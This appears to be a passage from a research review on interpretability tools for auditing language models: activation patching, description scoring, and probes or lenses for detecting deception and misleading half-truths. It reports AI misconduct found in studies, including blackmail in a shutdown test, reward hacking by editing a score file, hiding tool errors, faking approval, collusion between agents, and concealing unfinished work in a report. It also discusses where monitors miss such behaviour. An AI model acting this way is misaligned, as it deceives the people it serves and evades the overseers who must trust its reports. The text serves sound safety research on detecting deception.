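A reading can pass every wording check and still describe information the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the information, the auditor runs two prompts, one with the meaning and one without, and copies activations from one run into the other. Both prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up, which is why *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses only replaced words and misspellings that leave the token count unchanged.

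The auditor first changes the activations at the position where the reading appeared, then at every other position in turn, and finally at all of them together. Each step should run in both directions. Copying activations from the prompt without the meaning into the prompt with it removes the meaning, and copying the other way restores it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why one direction is not enough. If the output needs both of two parts, removing either one breaks it, but restoring one alone does nothing. Removing one part also does nothing if either is enough to produce the output, and in that case only the restoring test shows an effect.

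The table shows invented results for a span of 20 positions. A value of 100 means the model behaves as it does on the other prompt, and 0 means no change.

| Pattern | Remove: last position | Remove: best other position | Remove: all | Restore: last position | Restore: best other position | Restore: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathered at the last position | 95 | 2 | 100 | 95 | 2 | 100 |
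| Repeated, any position is enough | 2 | 2 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Repeated, the model averages | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Joint, two positions are needed | 95 | 95 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 100 |

A conflict of interest fits the last row. When the assistant recommends a drug that its operator sells, removing either fact removes the conflict.

The two middle rows show how redundancy can mislead an auditor. Suppose all 20 positions carry the meaning with strength 1 and a later attention head averages them. Setting one position to 0 lowers the average only to 0.95. If the model's answer switches when the average falls below 0.5, the auditor has to set 11 positions to 0 to see it switch. An auditor who tested one position at a time could conclude that none of them matters, although every one carries the meaning. The auditor should therefore measure the probability of the answer as well as the answer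 itself, and try larger and larger groups of positions. Random changes of the same size at the same positions show how much effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

The bridge example gives another pattern. If the prompts differ in both signs, changing either one alone has an effect, but changing both together has none. If the prompts differ only in the reply, only the reply's position will have an effect, and the meaning will look gathered there. The auditor has to vary both parts to tell whether the meaning is gathered or spread.

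*What's in a Name?* (2026) swaps activations between prompts with real and made-up drug names. In a medical model called Meditron3, the largest effect was 0.004 at the name's first token, 0.086 at the second-to-last and 0.176 at the last. The name's meaning seems to be mostly gathered at the last token. But the ending of a drug's name often indicates its class, so the effect there may be partly due to the last token's own spelling.

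In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the researchers saw no effect when they changed layer 18 attention at only the final position, but a large effect when they changed it at all 34 positions together. They infer that several positions each contribute too little to notice. A single strong position elsewhere could produce the same results, so the auditor also needs to change each position in turn.

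*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this step to the last five tokens of a prompt and finds a localised effect only at the last one. The model produces its answer at that token, so the information has to reach it wherever it was stored before. An effect there is therefore weak evidence that the model gathered a span's meaning at that position.

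Changing each of 100 positions separately and then all of them together, in both directions, takes 202 runs per layer. Testing every pair would take 4,950 runs per layer in each direction, so it makes sense to test pairs only among the positions selected in the first round.

### Scoring descriptions by segment

Auditors usually know a feature by its description, so the description needs checking too. In the original method, a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Later methods use simpler questions, such as whether a whole text should activate the feature, or whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one such system cut costs about 150-fold.

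Weng and colleagues split each text into eight segments and ask a model whether each segment activates the feature, instead of scoring individual tokens. Over 1,058 safety-related features, the segment scores correlated at 0.8 with token-level scores, and the model wrote about 55% less text. They caution that the method only approximates what happens at single tokens.

The loss of detail changes which errors the score penalises. Suppose a 64-token text has eight segments, and the writer changes plan over two of them (16 tokens). The description is "the writer changes plan", and a segment counts as active if any token in it activates the feature. The table shows the correlation for three features that could have this description.

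| Where the feature is active | Score by token | Score by segment |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the word "wait" | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| On two scattered tokens in each of the two segments | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| On all 16 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Segment scoring gives a fairer score to the second feature, which follows the change of plan but is active only intermittently. It also gives a much more lenient score to the first, which responds to a word. If the scorer judged only whether the whole text activates the feature, all three features would pass.

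This weakness affects the description scores of Wang and colleagues, who treat each 128-token text as one unit. They told the description-writing model not to look for a trigger word, so a feature for "wait" could get the description "reconsidering a plan" and score well, as long as most texts containing the word involve reconsidering. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) has a similar weakness because it uses the highest activation at any token, so one strongly activating token is enough to give a text a high value. Segment scores can support claims about passages only when combined with the cue-word checks.

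*Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out another weakness, which is that tests of whether a description matches given examples penalise descriptions that are too narrow but tolerate ones that are slightly too broad. An auditor can penalise the broad ones by having a model write new texts from the description and checking whether those texts activate the feature.

Some scores don't depend on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a description. Texts that activated the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and texts that didn't had 3.6. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the inactive texts, reached 0.969 accuracy, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838.

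Chen recommends repeating each test with descriptions shuffled between features. On newly built texts without such clues, one commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the right description and 0.013 when given a shuffled one. This is good evidence that the predictions depended on the description, but not that every detail in the description is true, as the confabulated descriptions from natural language autoencoders show.

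Chen also splits the correlation into one part that reflects which tokens within a text are active and another that reflects which texts are. For the same model, the parts were 0.285 and 0.045, so most of the score came from picking out tokens. In an older OpenAI dataset, knowing only each text's true average activation gave a correlation of 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions reached 0.160. An auditor who claims that a feature follows the meaning of a passage should report both parts, because a good overall score may come almost entirely from single words.

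## Whether intentions and misleading framings escape token-level tools

A model might plan to deceive, or slant a reply, in a way that no tool reading one position at a time can detect. To test this, a safety-relevant meaning can be classed as mainly span-level if a tool reading several positions detects it but the best tool of equal capacity reading any single position does not.

The condition on capacity matters because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a powerful enough reader of the last activation could in principle detect anything that follows from the preceding text. Without the condition, no meaning would count as span-level. A span reader might also do better only because it is a more flexible network, and the comparison by Hollinsworth and colleagues cannot rule this out. A fair test would train the same network twice, once on activations from several positions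 and once on a single activation copied into every input slot.

A tool that scores every position separately and keeps the highest score is still a single-position reader, because it must detect the meaning from one activation. A tool that averages the scores is a span reader. A clearly gathered meaning therefore never meets the criterion, but a joint meaning can, as can a repeated meaning too weak to detect at any one token.

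The conclusion also depends on the permitted false-alarm rate. Suppose each reader may flag 1% of honest replies. If the span reader catches 85% of deceptive replies and the single-position reader catches 15%, the meaning is mainly span-level, but not if the single-position reader catches 80%. If both catch 15%, the test is inconclusive, because the model may not represent the deception at all. The test should also leave out follow-up questions, which can make the model gather at one position a meaning that was previously spread out.

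### Every word comes from one activation

According to one general argument, intentions cannot escape single-position tools. A model computes its next-token probabilities from the top-layer activation at one position, so two contexts that produce the same activation there also produce the same probabilities. An intention that changes what the model writes must therefore change at least one of these activations, and an auditor who reads every position will read the changed one.

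This is true, but only the intention's effect on the next token has to reach that activation. Suppose a model chooses between favourable and neutral wording 20 times when describing a product. It would choose the favourable wording two thirds of the time with an intention to make the product look good, and half the time without it. The intention only has to double the odds at each choice, by adding 0.69 to the difference between the two options' scores. One favourable choice is 1.33 times as likely with the intention as without it, which is very weak evidence of the intention. If the choices are independent, 20 favourable choices in a row are 315 times as likely with the intention.

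Later tokens can also draw on different earlier positions. The model's goal might be stored in its instructions and an awkward fact in a table, with attention fetching each one only for the words that need it. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) gives evidence of such fetching from a card game played by copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One player's small talk secretly signals whether the card count is negative, neutral or hot, and another player decodes it. The researchers swapped the J-lens directions for "HOT" and "Negative" at every position except the last, where the model outputs the decoded count. The receiver then decoded 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% without the swap and at most 2% after swaps of random token pairs. The answer therefore depended on earlier positions, but possibly on only one of them, since the researchers changed them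 all together.

A concept can also be present at earlier positions with little visible effect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model did not write the word until its reply had to name the thought. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best relay J-lens directions between positions reduced the rate at which the model reported implanted thoughts from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not lower it.

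An auditor who reads only the end of a text could miss such a concept, but one who reads every position would find it, because "lightning" was present at each token of the message. So the reply to the general argument shows that an intention could be spread out, not that intentions usually are. There is also a reason to expect that they usually aren't. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the same swap of "France" for "China" changed the answers to four questions, about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. If models store a country once and reuse it for different purposes, they may do the same with a goal that affects every sentence of a reply.

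### What the lens has found in audits

In the blackmail test, the J-lens lists included "leverage" at the emails about the affair, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement, and "threatening" and "solution" at the last position before the reply. Early in the prompt, they also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as staged.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour by removing the lens directions for about 30 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model openly said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so the suspicion of a test was only one reason for its good behaviour. The result shows that single-token directions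 captured enough of the recognition to change what the model did, but not where the recognition was stored, because the researchers removed the directions at every position.

The table shows further cases from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

| What the model did | Words in the lens | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to find a software bug and invented one | "panic", then "fake" | The comma where it changed course, then the verb "add" |
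| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | Part of a field name, and the sentence in which it decided to make the edit |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result without saying so | "hiding", then "secret" | The start of the tool call, then just after the result |
| Had a second agent approve its action and treated that as human approval | "fake", "fraud" | The message it was writing |

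The word "fake" appeared at the token "add" before the model had written anything that suggested deception. The word "hiding" is weaker evidence because it appeared before the tool had returned the wrong result. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. These are case studies, so they show that one activation can reveal such thinking but not how often it does.

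Models deliberately trained to misbehave allow a more systematic check. Researchers trained one model on documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on coding tasks where it learned to cheat. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they started the reply with "I" and counted how often words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" reached the lens's top ten. These words were common in the cheating model and almost absent in a model without this training. The signal was weaker when averaged over the first 20 tokens of the model's own replies, so it seems to be concentrated at the start. However, the signal was already strong after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised cheating, so the words may partly reflect the content of the documents rather than an intention to cheat.

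Another model had learned to please biased reward models, the systems that score replies during training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's top 25 words at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model on any prompt. The researchers knew the hidden aim and counted the two words that described it. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen these words among more prominent ones such as "assistant" and "chat", and would still have had to work out how "reward" and "bias" were connected.

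### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a plan without a single-token name may not show up in the lens. A plan to mention a fault only after the deadline has passed might appear as "deadline", "fault" and "later", words that would look harmless in a project report. A lens that returns phrases could help, even if it reads the same activation.

They also warn that a well-practised behaviour may not pass through the representations that the lens detects. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish. Similarly, a model that had slanted thousands of summaries during training might slant the next one automatically, without "slant" or "mislead"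 appearing in the lens.

Neither gap shows that the missing meaning is span-level. The model's continued use of Spanish must depend on something in its activations, and a probe trained to recognise languages could probably detect it at a single position. When the lens finds nothing, an auditor should try another tool on the same activation before concluding that several positions are needed.

### Character traits and collusion

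Character traits look like better candidates for span-level meanings. Der and colleagues say that signals about a model's persona are spread over many tokens. As evidence, they cite 2025 work by Chen and others on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits. This makes a trait a repeated meaning, but it meets the criterion only if the signal at every single token is too weak to detect. A trait that is clear at all 500 tokens of a reply does not meet it, because a token-level tool could easily detect the trait at any one of them.

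Some information about persona is also concentrated at one token. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens at the word "Assistant", which opens the model's turn. They also often ranked high after the assistant had gradually drifted from its usual character over conversations of roughly one to eight thousand tokens, but not when the system prompt simply identified the assistant as Claude. The model therefore seems to summarise a property of a long conversation at a single position, although "fictional" is much less informative than a description of the character.

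Collusion involves a relation between agents that need not appear in any single agent's activations. Molinari and Bettineschi used a benchmark in which four agents work on a task and, in some runs, two of them have private instructions to work against it. They read each agent at the token just before its reply. Of 100 colluding agents, 86 had at least one word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among the top ten words at one or more of 20 layers. When the same agents had honest instructions, 33 of them also had such a word.

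Words for remorse appeared in the readings of 51 colluders and 3 honest agents, and words for concealment in those of 14 colluders and 1 honest agent. At least 29 of the 33 false alarms therefore came from words for misrepresentation alone. Those words also suit honest work such as checking a disputed audit, so remorse and concealment are better warning signs. The colluders' prompts contained their instructions, so these readings may partly reflect text the agents had just read.

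To detect the relation itself, the researchers looked for concepts that only two agents shared. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the colluding pair shared a concept from these three groups that neither honest agent had. In 4 of 50 honest runs, a pair shared one that no other agent had. The researchers also built a detector that compares pairs without labelled examples. Its average AUROC over four models was 0.921 on the main scenarios, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples. It fell to 0.519, close to chance, on scenarios where agents had different roles, because honest agents with related jobs also share concepts.

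One case study involves something close to a misleading framing. The colluding agents wanted a biased hiring system approved and were instructed to question the statistics in a critical audit. While one of them wrote its objections, its lens readings included "misinterpret" at the word "significance" and "biased" at the word "outcome". An objection about statistical significance need not be false, so these readings suggest that single positions can reveal when defensible statements are being used to mislead. The researchers listed only words that were absent when an honest version of the agent read the same text, so the contrast between the two agents partly results from this selection.

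### A misleading reply, sentence by sentence

Suppose a head teacher gives a model a report on a reading programme and asks whether the programme works. The report says that pupils' scores rose by six points in a year, but that scores at similar schools without the programme rose by nine. Most teachers like the programme. Flu closed all the schools for a week. The model replies:

1. "Reading scores rose by six points in the programme's first year."
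2. "Most teachers want to keep it."
3. "The improvement came despite a week of closures."

All three sentences are true, but the head teacher will probably conclude that the programme works.

The first sentence gives only the favourable number. It isn't misleading yet, because the next sentence could give the result from the other schools. A truth probe should classify the first sentence as true. If the model has compared the two numbers, the activation at "six" might also show that the result is poor.

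The second sentence changes the subject where the comparison would naturally come. The model makes this choice at the full stop after the first sentence, where the activation has to favour "Most" over a word such as "But". A model that planned to give the comparison at the end of its reply could also favour "Most", so this is not enough to identify deception.

In the third sentence, "despite" suggests that the improvement would otherwise have been larger, although the closures affected the other schools too. A lens might show a word like "excuse" there. The order of the sentences also helps the misleading framing, since the head teacher has heard two good things about the programme by then.

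The omission becomes final only when the model outputs the marker that ends its turn. Until then, the model can at most plan to leave the comparison out. The activation just before the marker is therefore a good place to look for a meaning gathered from many tokens. But that activation only has to favour stopping, which it would also do if the model had overlooked the comparison.

Suppose an auditor has two readings: $m$ is 1 if the report contains an unfavourable comparison and 0 if not, and $r$ is 1 if the reply mentions that comparison and 0 if not. The reply misleads by omission when $m = 1$ and $r = 0$, the only case where $m - r = 1$. A linear probe that receives both numbers can therefore detect the omission, whereas it could not detect the agreement of signs in the bridge example. However, $r$ is 0 only if the comparison is missing from every part of the reply, so the auditor has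 to search the whole reply, for example by taking the highest score for a mention. The auditor cannot detect the omission from the activations in the report alone, because the model computed them before it wrote the reply.

### Experiments on half-truths

Most research on lie detectors aims to detect false statements. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that detecting statements the model knows to be false would also catch strategic deception, though with more misses. It suggests asking the model follow-up questions and testing the answers. This could turn an omission into a lie, for instance if the model left out that other schools had done better and then denied it when asked. If the model answered truthfully, the detector would find nothing wrong, even though the first reply was misleading.

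Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested misleading statements that are not false. Each of the 97 questions had an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9b picked the misleading answer 74 times.

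Berger then trained probes to distinguish true from false statements, using the outputs of ten attention heads at the last token. One version used the statements alone, and the other used them as answers to questions. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer that the probes classified as false.

| Model | Input | Misleading | Lies | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer alone | 54 | 84 | 23 |
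| Llama-3.1-8B | Question and answer | 74 | 84 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | Answer alone | 57 | 79 | 28 |
| Mistral-7B | Question and answer | 82 | 65 | 19 |
| Gemma-2-9b | Answer alone | 47 | 84 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b | Question and answer | 64 | 80 | 5 |

When given only the answer, all three probes caught lies significantly more often than misleading answers, which supports Berger's warning about relying on lie detectors. But they also classified misleading answers as false about 30 percentage points more often than honest ones. The answers could not be misleading without the question, so some of the signal must come from their content or wording. When the question was included, the gap between misleading and honest answers grew to between 59 and 67 points, so a single token position can apparently reflect how an answer relates to its question.

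That relation may not be deception, since many of the misleading answers don't answer the question. Adding irrelevant but harmless answers, such as "Hippos live in Africa", would show whether the probes detect anything more than irrelevance. The models in the probe experiment also read the answers instead of choosing them, so the results concern misleading text, not an intention to mislead.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes separately on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. None of the three was consistently the best training data. Omissions gave the highest average AUROC at the shallower of two layers, and exaggerations did at the deeper one. The tests contained only false answers and denials, so they show whether training on omissions helps a probe detect lies, but not whether the probe can detect omissions. At test time, the probes always averaged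 over the whole reply.

Agents sometimes omit facts from their reports. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday computer tasks under various kinds of pressure. Of the 414 deceptive runs they could classify by type, 69 (17%) involved concealing a known fact. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It stopped removing songs after receiving a notice that threatened its future eligibility for such work, then reported the additions and marked the task as complete. To recognise this as deceptive, an auditor has to connect the request, the notice and the report.

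The same study tested probes that keep the highest score at any token, but 37 of the 39 deceptive runs in that test contained an explicit false claim. The probes' AUROC of 0.943 is therefore almost no evidence of how well they detect concealment. The researchers also replayed the runs through a different model, whose activations need not reflect the original agent's intentions.

Monitors that read only text have trouble with omissions too. *RCMN* (2026) finds that models can often tell how people are likely to interpret a misleading public message, but are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads, particularly when it leaves something out. After competing in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, the research group EleutherAI described deception through omission or distorted reporting as "still off the map" for current benchmarks.

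None of these experiments compares a single-position reader with a span reader on misleading truths, so the main question about framings remains open.

### An experiment that would test the criterion

The reading programme suggests a suitable design. Researchers would vary how much the other schools improved and whether the reply mentions it.

| | Other schools gained nine points | Other schools gained three points |
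|---|---|---|
| Reply leaves out the comparison | Misleading | Fair |
| Reply includes the comparison | Fair | Fair |

The replies in the top row are identical, so a tool that considers only the reply's wording cannot tell them apart. The report is the same throughout the left column, so detecting the unfavourable comparison isn't enough either. The researchers should score these two contrasts separately. If they combined all four cells in equal numbers, a probe that detected only the unfavourable comparison would reach an AUROC of 0.83 without any information about the reply. With separate scoring, the same probe would get 1.0 on the top row and 0.5 on the left column.

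Researchers would need many topics, with different ones for training and testing, and would run the model on the whole conversation without a follow-up question. They would then train two versions of a network with the same layers. The first would read a single activation, and they would try the one at the end of the reply, at each full stop and at the key number in the report. They would also try a scan that keeps the highest score. The second version would read the report and the reply together.

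If the single-position version works as well as the span version at the end of the reply, the model has gathered the information about the mismatch there. If only the span version succeeds on both contrasts, the misleading framing meets the criterion for a mainly span-level meaning. If both versions fail but a text monitor with access to the report succeeds, the auditor should use the text monitor.

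A successful span reader might have computed the mismatch itself, even if the model never detected it. To test for an intention, the researchers could give the model a reason to favour the programme and keep the cases where it left out the comparison. They could then insert the same replies into conversations where the model had no such reason and had not written them. Both sets would mislead the head teacher equally, so a tool that separates them must be responding to something other than how misleading the replies are. The test should also include conversations where the model has that reason but gives the comparison anyway, to check that the tool isn't responding only to the stated reason.
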